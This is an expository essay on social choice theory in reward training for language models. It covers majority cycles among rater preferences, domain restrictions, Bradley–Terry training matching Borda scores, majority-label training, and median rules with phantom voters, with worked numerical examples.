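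Some inconsistency isn't random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare items such as jokes, the populations of cities, and people a runaway car might hit. They repeated every comparison many times, with different wordings and the items in both orders. If a judge with one ranking and ordinary noise prefers A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 80 percent of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80 percent of the time.

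The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly all the tests. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Keeping the wording and order fixed didn't eliminate the violations.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internally consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The mixture contained from one to about five rankings, depending on the model and the task.

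If human raters behave like this, one person can reproduce the bakery cycle alone. A rater who applied one of the three bakery rankings at random to each comparison would prefer A to B two times in three, and likewise B to C and C to A. Majority voting among such raters would probably produce a cycle, and adding more raters would make a cycle more likely.

Black's theorem can still help here. In a large pool, the expected vote is the same whether two rankings belong to two people or to one person on different days. If every ranking the raters apply is single-peaked on the same axis, the expected majorities can't form a cycle, even though some raters will contradict themselves.

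A developer could find out which kind of inconsistency its raters have by asking them to judge the same pairs again after a delay. Raters who make occasional slips will usually repeat their earlier answers, and should mostly reverse them when the responses are hard for them to tell apart. Raters who switch between standards may reverse even clear preferences, and should tend to reverse several related choices at once.

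## Why open-ended text makes the restrictions hard to meet

An election has a handful of candidates, but a language model can answer one prompt in more ways than anyone could list. Halpern and colleagues call the set of possible responses "effectively unbounded". This is a reason to doubt that any of the restrictions will hold, since each must hold for every set of three responses. Responses can differ in several ways at once, so raters will probably rank some three of them in all three of the rotated orders that a cycle requires. When responses are nearly identical, raters have little but personal quirks to judge by. Training also searches through responses that no rater has seen, so a restriction that held in the raters' data could fail on those responses.

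Each of these steps can be disputed. Whether a theorem by Liu and colleagues settles the matter anyway depends largely on how they assume raters' rankings arise.

### One bad triple is enough

A set of m responses contains m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 triples, and value restriction fails if any of them contains a full rotation. Suppose each triple independently has a 1 percent chance of failing.

| Responses | Triples | Chance that at least one fails |
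|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4% |
| 10 | 120 | 70% |
| 100 | 161,700 | virtually 100% |

For a set of a hundred responses to pass at least half the time, no more than about one triple in 233,000 could fail. Elkind and colleagues call a restriction hereditary if it still holds after any raters or responses are removed. Value restriction and single-peakedness are both hereditary, so a developer can't make a set with a failing triple pass by adding more responses.

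The assumption of independence is only for illustration, because triples overlap. Among ten responses, each pair belongs to eight triples, so a rater's opinion on that pair affects all eight. If 1 percent of triples fail, the share of ten-response sets containing a failing triple could be anywhere from 1 percent (if every triple fails in the affected sets) to 100 percent (if the failures are spread as evenly as possible).

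In real rankings, failures of single-peakedness seem to be partly concentrated in certain profiles. When Gordienko and colleagues used metrics to rank language models, 93 percent of three-model profiles were single-peaked. If each triple failed independently 7 percent of the time, 48 percent of five-model profiles and 0.2 percent of nine-model profiles would have been single-peaked. The actual shares were 59 and 23 percent. Even so, Elkind and colleagues report that the real data sets closest to single-peakedness typically have few alternatives.

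A triple of responses can break value restriction without producing a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses. Practically every such population includes all six rankings and so breaks value restriction, but only about 6 percent produced a majority cycle.

The number of triples also matters less in practice because real candidate sets are small and each prompt is a separate vote. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and four responses to each contains 400,000 triples, more than a single set of a hundred responses. But a failure on one prompt doesn't affect the others, and at the 1 percent rate about 96,000 of the prompts would have no failures. Each prompt can have its own axis, such as caution for a question about medicines and formality for a cover letter.

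This is a good reply if the developer only needs consistent majorities among the responses that raters compare, but it is weaker for a reward model, which also has to score new responses from the language model.

### Three raters and three free attributes

A simple construction shows that some triples will fail if raters weigh attributes differently and a writer can set those attributes freely. The number of triples alone doesn't show that any fail.

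Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. Three raters judge each response on detail (d), encouragement (e) and brevity (b), each on a scale from 0 to 10. All three want more of everything, but they use different weights:

- Rater 1: 3d + e + b
- Rater 2: 2d + 2e + b
- Rater 3: d + e + b

These weights are linearly independent, which means that no rater's list of weights is a combination of multiples of the other two. The three equations therefore have exactly one solution for any scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ that we want the raters to give:

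d = (s₁ − s₃)/2, e = s₂ − s₃ − d, b = 2s₃ − s₂.

We can make the raters disagree in any way we like by choosing their scores first and then working out what text would get those scores. We produced the following responses by choosing scores that make the majority's preferences form a cycle.

| Response | Detail | Encouragement | Brevity | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
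| A | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 26 | 24 | 15 |
| B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 25 | 26 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 7 | 24 | 25 | 16 |

Rater 1 ranks the responses A, B, C, rater 2 ranks them B, C, A, and rater 3 ranks them C, A, B. None of the responses is extreme. The same method would produce any other combination of three rankings, and it works for any number of responses because we solve the equations separately for each one.

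In a large pool whose weights vary continuously, almost any three raters have linearly independent weights. Some three texts would then make those raters' rankings a full rotation, which is enough to break value restriction for the whole pool. Whether there is also a majority cycle depends on everyone else's weights too. If the weights are symmetric around a centre, as in an earlier example, no set of texts produces a cycle. The construction is therefore strong evidence against an exact restriction but much weaker evidence against majority voting.

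Writers can't set all attributes freely, though. Detail takes up space, so suppose that brevity always equals 10 − d. The raters' scores become 10 + 2d + e for rater 1, 10 + d + 2e for rater 2 and 10 + e for rater 3. For any two responses, the difference between rater 2's scores is half the difference between rater 1's plus 1.5 times the difference between rater 3's. So whenever raters 1 and 3 prefer the same response, rater 2 prefers it too. The raters' preferences are therefore single-crossing, with rater 2 in the middle, and the majority ranking is the same as rater 2's.

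The trade-off between detail and brevity prevents a cycle because it leaves one rater's priorities between those of the other two. The earlier cycle over helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity arose despite a trade-off. Each response's three scores added up to 6, so more of two attributes meant less of the third, and a rater who cared only about clarity in effect wanted less of the other two.

Cycles are also less likely when raters share a taste for quality. Suppose response A were better written and gained half a point on each attribute as a result. Its scores would rise to 28.5, 26.5 and 16.5, all three raters would rank it first, and the cycle would disappear. Raters who want broadly the same things can form a cycle only over responses of similar overall quality.

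Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. If their rankings were random, they would rarely find one that beat all the others. But some rentals are better than others, and someone who likes the beach will probably rank all the beach houses fairly high. Groups therefore usually manage to choose.

The argument from quality may weaken as models improve. If every candidate response is accurate and well written, raters can't use quality to choose between them and have to rely on attributes that they weigh differently from one another.

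### Paraphrases of the same answer

Versions of the same answer differ least in quality. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt often cluster around a few kinds of answer, and many differ only in wording, order or length. Raters may slightly prefer some of these versions to others, but a developer can learn little from those preferences about what makes an answer good.

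Suppose raters rank three versions of an answer more or less at random. The chance that their rankings violate value restriction is 32 percent with five raters, 86 percent with ten, and more than 99.9 percent with 25. A candidate set that includes three paraphrases will therefore almost certainly violate value restriction if the panel is large. The chance of a majority cycle among the three versions, however, stays below 9 percent.

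Even a cycle may do no harm. If each rater places the three versions next to one another, in whatever order, all three have the same results against every other response, and the cycle stays within the cluster. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when no majority is tied, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. If the only cycle is among three paraphrases, a developer can give them equal scores and still follow every other majority.

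Raters may not treat nearly identical texts as equivalent. Adding one sentence that tells the user to see a doctor changes little of a response's text, but some raters might then move the response from first place to last. A majority cycle among such texts could therefore matter.

Near-copies also cause a problem for reward training that doesn't involve cycles. Suppose 70 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 30 rank them B, C, A. The majority ranking is A, B, C. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each rival, so A scores 70 percent and B scores 65 percent. Suppose we then add a near-copy of C that every rater ranks next to C, half of them just above it and half just below. A's score stays at 70 percent, but B's rises to 77 percent because all the raters prefer B to both versions of C.

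If every pair is compared equally often, a flexible Bradley–Terry model now ranks B above A, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The majority ranking still has A first.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight when many other responses are similar to it. In the example, the two versions of C would share the weight that C had alone, and B's score would return to 65 percent. The correction needs a measure of how different two texts are, and the sentence about the doctor shows why choosing one is hard. A measure based on wording would treat the two responses as near-copies, while one based on raters' reactions might not.

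### Responses that no rater has compared

The responses that training favours may be unlike anything in the sample that raters judged.

Even for responses of the same kind as those tested, a test that finds no failures gives limited assurance. If 1 percent of triples break the restriction, a random sample of 300 triples will still contain no failures about 5 percent of the time. At the same 1 percent rate, 70 percent of ten-response sets would contain at least one failing triple if triples were independent. Training also favors high-scoring responses rather than picking at random, so the sample may be weak evidence of raters' preferences among the responses that training produces.

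Large majorities on every pair tested don't rule out a cycle either. Sauermann's worst case, applied to a hundred responses, allows only a hundred rankings, all equally common. One ranks the responses in order from 1 to 100. Each of the others starts with a different response and follows the same order, returning to response 1 after response 100. Each response is preferred to the next one by 99 percent of raters, and 99 percent also prefer response 100 to response 1. A developer could start with response 100, make a hundred successive changes, each with 99 percent support, and end up with response 100 again.

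A domain can exclude nearly every ranking and still make a Condorcet winner less likely than if all rankings were allowed and equally likely. For example, if a hundred responses are arranged in a circle, each of three raters could independently pick a random starting point and rank the responses in order from there. This allows only a hundred different rankings, but the chance of a Condorcet winner is about 3 percent, compared with roughly a quarter if all rankings are equally likely. Sauermann proves that no other way of distributing rankings among independent voters makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

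It is hard to think of real texts that people would rank like this, because every rater would have to follow the same circular order, each starting from a different text. But the example shows that a developer can't infer a consistent overall ranking from strong agreement on small changes.

In practice, training reaches only part of the response space. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits the search, and models tend to write similar responses to the same prompt anyway. Liu and colleagues also note that developers stop fine-tuning early.

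These limits weaken as the developer optimises harder. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. When β is 30, a lead of only 0.1 in score multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by about 20. When majority preferences among responses form a cycle, a lead that small may reflect only which raters happened to compare which pairs.

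### When cycles become nearly certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three raters, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. They assume that each rater independently draws a ranking at random. In the simplest version of the result, all rankings are equally likely, which is called impartial culture.

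The proof divides the responses into non-overlapping triples. With three raters, each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ninety-nine responses make 33 triples, and the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15 percent. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 85 percent, because the many other triples can also form cycles.

Multiplying the chances is valid here because a random ranking of one triple gives no information about the ranking of another. But a real rater who prefers the shortest of three replies will probably also prefer the shortest of three others, and if raters disagree only about length, no triple forms a cycle. Impartial culture removes all such patterns and gives every ranking a positive probability, which is the opposite of a domain restriction. Because the theorem assumes no restriction, it can't be evidence that raters' preferences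 lack one.

Liu and colleagues also prove the result for the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

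| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20/60 |
| B, A, C | 15/60 |
| A, C, B | 10/60 |
| C, A, B | 6/60 |
| B, C, A | 5/60 |
| C, B, A | 4/60 |

All six rankings occur, so a large population violates value restriction. But (20 + 10 + 6)/60 = 3/5 of the population prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and 3/4 prefer A to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C.

The same holds for any weights. As Liu and colleagues show, the Luce model is equivalent to one in which a rater draws a separate random waiting time for each response, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ, and ranks the shortest time first. Only the times for i and j affect how the rater compares those two, and the chance that i has the shorter time is

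λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

This share is more than one half exactly when λᵢ is larger than λⱼ, so the majority in an unlimited population ranks responses by weight. If all the weights differ, the majority relation is transitive. A Bradley–Terry model with scores r = log λ gives the same shares, so a standard reward model could describe this population perfectly. Yet by the theorem, cycles are nearly certain in any fixed panel drawn from it. Under impartial culture, the population splits evenly on every pair, so it has no cycle of strict majorities either.

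The cycles therefore come from the finite panel of raters. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle is 1/30 for a panel of three and below 1/1,000 for a panel of 101.

Cycles still become nearly certain in a panel of any fixed size because the theorem assumes that all the weights lie between two fixed limits. As the number of responses grows, more of them have almost equal weights. Suppose a hundred responses have weights that rise from 1 to 2, with the same ratio between each weight and the next. Only 50.2 percent of the population then prefers the better of two neighbouring responses, and a developer would need more than 300,000 raters for that lead to be two standard errors. A panel of ordinary size will get many of these comparisons wrong, and the mistakes can easily form a cycle.

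The guarantee in the proof also weakens as the panel grows. If no weight is more than twice another, guaranteeing a 50% chance of a cycle takes about 29,000 responses with three raters and about 17 million with five. Cycles actually become likely with far fewer responses, but the guarantee does not cover the preferences of the public as a whole.

If the panel is the group whose preferences count, such as a committee of five that sets a company's policy, then its cycles reflect the group's actual preferences, and adding raters is not the right remedy. The wider public may also have cyclic majorities, for example if it contains three separate camps. The Luce model is not evidence for or against this, because it assumes that all raters draw from the same distribution and so has no camps.

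### When only the best response matters

A developer who wants only the best response needs a Condorcet winner, not a complete ranking. Elkind and colleagues note that having a Condorcet winner is not hereditary, so adding a response can create a winner where there was only a cycle.

If a small panel ranks responses at random, however, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. Sauermann shows that with three raters and n responses, the chance of a winner is about 2.78/√n when n is large, or roughly 9 percent for 1,000 responses and 3 percent for 10,000. For larger panels of fixed size, the chance falls faster as n grows, at a rate that gets closer to 1/n the larger the panel is.

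Liu and colleagues find essentially the same rate in the Luce model, even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest. Having a minority of raters with orderly preferences also makes little difference. In a panel of eleven, four raters could hold any rankings at all, and the chance of a winner would still fall to zero if the other seven followed the Luce model.

These results fix the number of raters and let the number of responses grow. A developer with many raters and a short list of responses is in a very different position. Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and each of its 99 rivals has a weight of 1, so two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival. In a panel of three raters, it loses to any given rival 26 percent of the time, and it has 99 rivals to beat. In a panel of 101, it beats all 99 at least 97 percent of the time.

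*Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, a mathematical study of independent voters, fixes the number of candidates and lets the number of voters grow. If the population has a clear majority on every pair, a large enough sample will reproduce those majorities and therefore any Condorcet winner. If the population is evenly split, chance still matters however large the sample. When all rankings are equally likely, the limiting probability of a Condorcet winner falls toward zero as candidates are added.

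Liu and colleagues do not settle what happens when the numbers of raters and responses grow together. That case is closer to the situation of a developer who keeps collecting judgments while the model keeps writing new text. The best of ten responses may lose to an eleventh that the model writes after further training, and the developer would have to ask raters again to find out.

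## What reward training and the choice of question can do with the structure

A restriction on preferences guarantees that majority votes over a candidate set are consistent. This helps a developer only if the training method follows those votes, and standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't. It ranks responses by Borda score, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to a rival, averaged over all rivals. A developer can fix this by taking the majority vote on each pair before training. A developer can also ask raters for a setting on a scale, such as the length of an answer, instead of asking them about whole texts.

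### Why reward training follows Borda scores

Suppose raters compare every pair equally often and training can give each response any score r. Let P(y over z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) be the share the model predicts when y's score is t higher than z's. Training minimises the sum of

−P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

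Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

for every response y, where both sums run over y's rivals z. The right side is y's Borda score times the number of rivals, and the left side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. Training therefore matches each response's average result, but it need not match the result for any particular pair.

If we add a comparison of y with itself, worth one half, to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

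### Five raters with single-peaked preferences

Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C. The profile is also single-crossing, value-restricted and group-separable, so it meets every restriction discussed so far. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, and most raters rank A first.

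If a response gets one point each time a rater prefers it to another, B has 2 + 5 = 7 points, A has 3 + 3 = 6 and C has 2. Bradley–Terry training therefore gives B the highest score.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions average 60 percent, which is correct, but the model has the wrong winner between A and B.

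If the developer removes C, A leads B by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score, although no rater has changed their mind. So independence of irrelevant alternatives fails even on a single-peaked profile. The order can also flip if C becomes rarer. When the developer draws the responses at random, Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem weights each rival by how often it is drawn. If A and B are drawn equally often, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

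Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the same profile on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons between colours and trained the model to name a favourite. With three colours, the model almost always named the colour in B's position, but when they left out the third, it almost always named the colour in A's position. The answers were single words and the raters were simulated, so the result confirms the theory only under nearly ideal conditions. In ordinary training, the penalty for moving away from the original model would weaken the effect.

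There is a case for B. Nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that please a narrow majority. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The case for B is stronger if C is a serious alternative, because ranking A below C then suggests a strong dislike of A. If C is just something the model happened to write, it is hard to see why it should decide between A and B.

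Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scores also give raters a reason to lie. If two of the three raters who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for C.

### Taking the majority vote before training

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing all the labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The earlier condition still applies, but every share is now 1 or 0, so the right side of the condition counts the rivals a response beats. Ranking responses by this count is called the Copeland rule.

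If the majority relation is transitive and has no ties, the Copeland ranking is the majority ranking. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none. So with majority labels and a reward model that can score responses freely, a restriction that prevents cycles also guarantees that the model ranks responses as the majority does. Without such a restriction, three responses in a cycle would still get equal scores.

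Majority labels without a cycle never conflict, so training can always reduce the loss by spreading the scores further apart, and no finite scores minimize it. Adding a small penalty on the squared scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their proof, fixes this without changing the order.

The labels also discard the size of each majority. With that penalty, A's 3 to 2 lead over B produces the same score difference as B's unanimous lead over C. Xiao and colleagues themselves worry about ignoring minorities, and suggest that if 60 percent of raters prefer one response and 40 percent the other, a fairer model might write each in that proportion. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores preserve those odds when there are only two responses, but majority labels erase them.

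A majority vote also requires several raters per pair. Xiao and colleagues assume that developers usually pay for only one, since a second would double the cost. Every recorded share is then already 1 or 0, and ordinary training recovers whatever consistent ranking the labels contain. They offer this to explain why reward training works so well in practice. But each label then reflects only one person's opinion. Suppose one of the five raters in the example is picked at random to label each pair. The labels then match the majority ranking only 36 percent of the time and form a cycle 24 percent of the time, even though the raters' preferences are single-peaked.

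More raters help, especially if the same people judge every pair. Suppose a large population is divided 60 to 40 between the same two rankings. If a separate panel of 25 raters judges each pair, all three majorities are right 72 percent of the time. If one panel of 25 judges all the pairs, that rises to 85 percent, and the majorities never form a cycle because the panel members' rankings are still single-peaked. With four responses per prompt, a single panel would make 150 comparisons or give 25 full rankings.

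### A reward model that can express the ranking

The discussion so far has assumed that training can give each response any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it may be unable to produce the majority ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They prove that training such a model on majority labels produces the majority ranking if some set of weights can produce it. Sometimes no set of weights can, even when each rater's own ranking fits some set of weights.

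Suppose four responses have the following scores for detail and warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

Rater 1 cares only about detail and ranks the responses A, B, D, C. Rater 2 cares only about warmth and ranks them B, C, D, A. Rater 3 wants as little of both as possible and ranks them A, C, D, B. The profile is value-restricted, and the majority ranking is A, B, C, D.

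Let u be the weight on detail and w the weight on warmth. Putting A above B requires u > 6w, and putting C above D requires w > 2u. These inequalities can hold together only if u and w are both negative. But B has more detail and more warmth than C, so negative weights would put C above B, which contradicts the majority ranking. So no linear reward on these two features gives that ranking.

For such cases, Ge and colleagues propose filling the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. Here, the result is A, B, D, C, which reverses one majority. A third feature that varied independently of the other two would allow the full majority ranking. Modern reward models are much more flexible, but they use the same parameters for every prompt, so they can't adjust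 each score freely either.

### Asking for a setting

A developer can ask raters a question whose possible answers already lie on a line, instead of asking them to rank texts. Suppose five raters are asked how long answers to medical questions should be, and they say 50, 100, 150, 300 and 600 words. The median rule chooses the middle one, 150. If the raters' preferences over length are single-peaked, 150 words also beats any other length in a majority vote, by Black's theorem.

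The median rule also gives these raters no reason to lie. The rater who wants 600 words can't raise the median by asking for more, because their answer is already above it, and asking for fewer than 150 would only lower it. The same reasoning applies to raters below the median, and the rater at 150 already gets the length they want. Raters could manipulate an average much more easily. Honest answers average 240 words, but the rater who wants 600 could get exactly that by asking for 2,400.

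In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may hold any ranking and a rule can select any of three or more outcomes, voters can sometimes gain by lying unless one person decides everything. The median rule avoids this problem because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules never reward lying. He considered rules that use only raters' favourites, treat all raters alike and never choose an outcome when everyone would prefer another. The ones that never reward lying are exactly those that take the median of the n raters' favourites and n − 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms. Earlier, a phantom voter was used to break ties, but here phantoms let a developer decide how much support a change needs.

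Suppose five raters choose a setting from 0 (most cautious) to 10 (most permissive), and their favourites are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9.

| Four phantoms | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0, two at 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
| Three at 0, one at 10 | 3 | As permissive as four of the five raters want |
| All at 0 | 2 | The most cautious rater decides |
| All at 4 | 4 | The default of 4 stays unless all raters want to move it the same way |

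A developer could therefore require a large majority for permissive settings without giving raters a reason to exaggerate.

### Voting on several settings at once

With two or more scales, a developer can take the median on each separately. This works only if preferences are separable, meaning that what a rater wants on one scale doesn't depend on the settings of the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that raters' preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness often aren't separable, because a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk. A rater might also want a cautious model to write long answers that explain its caution, but a permissive model to be brief. That rater can't choose an answer length without knowing how cautious the model will be.

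Even when preferences are separable, a response that combines the median on each dimension can lose a majority vote. In the painkiller example, the median directness is 0 and the median level of detail is −0.5. A response at (0.65, −0.12) is closer than (0, −0.5) to the ideal points of raters 1 and 3, so it wins by 2 to 1.

The developer's choice of questions can also change the result and which raters are furthest from it. Suppose the developer turned both axes by 30 degrees, so that each question covered a mixture of directness and detail. The medians would then give the point (0.43, 0.25), and the rater furthest from the result would be rater 2 instead of rater 1.

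Separate votes can even produce a combination that every rater likes less than another combination. Suppose raters vote on three possible additions to answers about health, and each rater's satisfaction is the sum of their points below.

| Rater | Warning | List of sources | Follow-up question | All three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
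| 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Each addition wins by 2 to 1, so the model makes all three, although every rater would prefer none of them. Separate votes don't record that each rater dislikes one addition much more than they like the other two.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use medians in reward training. They show that one lying rater can seriously distort existing methods. They prove that, without further assumptions, any method that never rewards lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters. Their method estimates each rater's weights on a list of features, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A rater then gains little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

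This guarantee requires the developer to be able to set each feature independently. The sign of a feature's median weight then decides whether the model should have as much or as little of it as possible, and a false report about one feature can't affect how another is set. The guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, more detail always means less brevity.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each choice between two responses as a separate issue. They assume that a rater's satisfaction is the sum of the benefits from each choice. A false vote on one choice then can't improve the outcome of another, so raters never gain by lying. They show that ordinary reward training also has this property if raters label without error and the trained model faces the same choices as the raters did.

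This result differs from the five-rater example, where lying about B and C helped A win, because the developer uses the scores differently. In the example, the model always writes the highest-scoring response. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it repeatedly chooses between two responses at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. A rater who lied about B and C would then get C more often when the model chose between those two. Their guarantee also requires features that capture everything raters care about.

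### From a setting back to text

Putting the options on a line doesn't make preferences single-peaked, as the rater who disliked hedging showed. When preferences aren't single-peaked, a rater can gain by lying under the median rule. Suppose that rater's favourite on the caution scale is 10, while two others choose 0 and 5. The median is 5, the option that rater likes least. By claiming to want 0, the rater changes the median to 0, which they prefer to 5.

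Single-peaked preferences are more plausible for length than for caution. A developer can check whether preferences are single-peaked by asking some raters to rank several settings. Discussion before the vote may also help raters move toward a shared axis, as it did for participants in the Deliberative Polls.

A setting also leaves most of the text undecided. Two answers about painkillers can both be 150 words long and differ in accuracy, tone and warnings. If raters choose between such answers by comparing the texts, cycles become possible again. Fixing the length helps most when raters disagree along only two dimensions and length is one of them, because the remaining disagreement then lies on a line. If they disagree along three dimensions, including length, fixing it still leaves two.

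A single setting also has to cover many prompts. A rater might want 50 words about the dose of a medicine and 600 about a new diagnosis, so a setting of 150 words would suit neither. The developer can ask about each type of question separately, but as the types get narrower, this becomes almost as much work as rating individual responses.

Raters also need to understand the scale the same way. A length of 150 words means the same to everyone, but a caution level of 7 doesn't unless the developer shows sample responses for each level. Raters would then be judging texts again, and their choices might reflect how well the samples are written.
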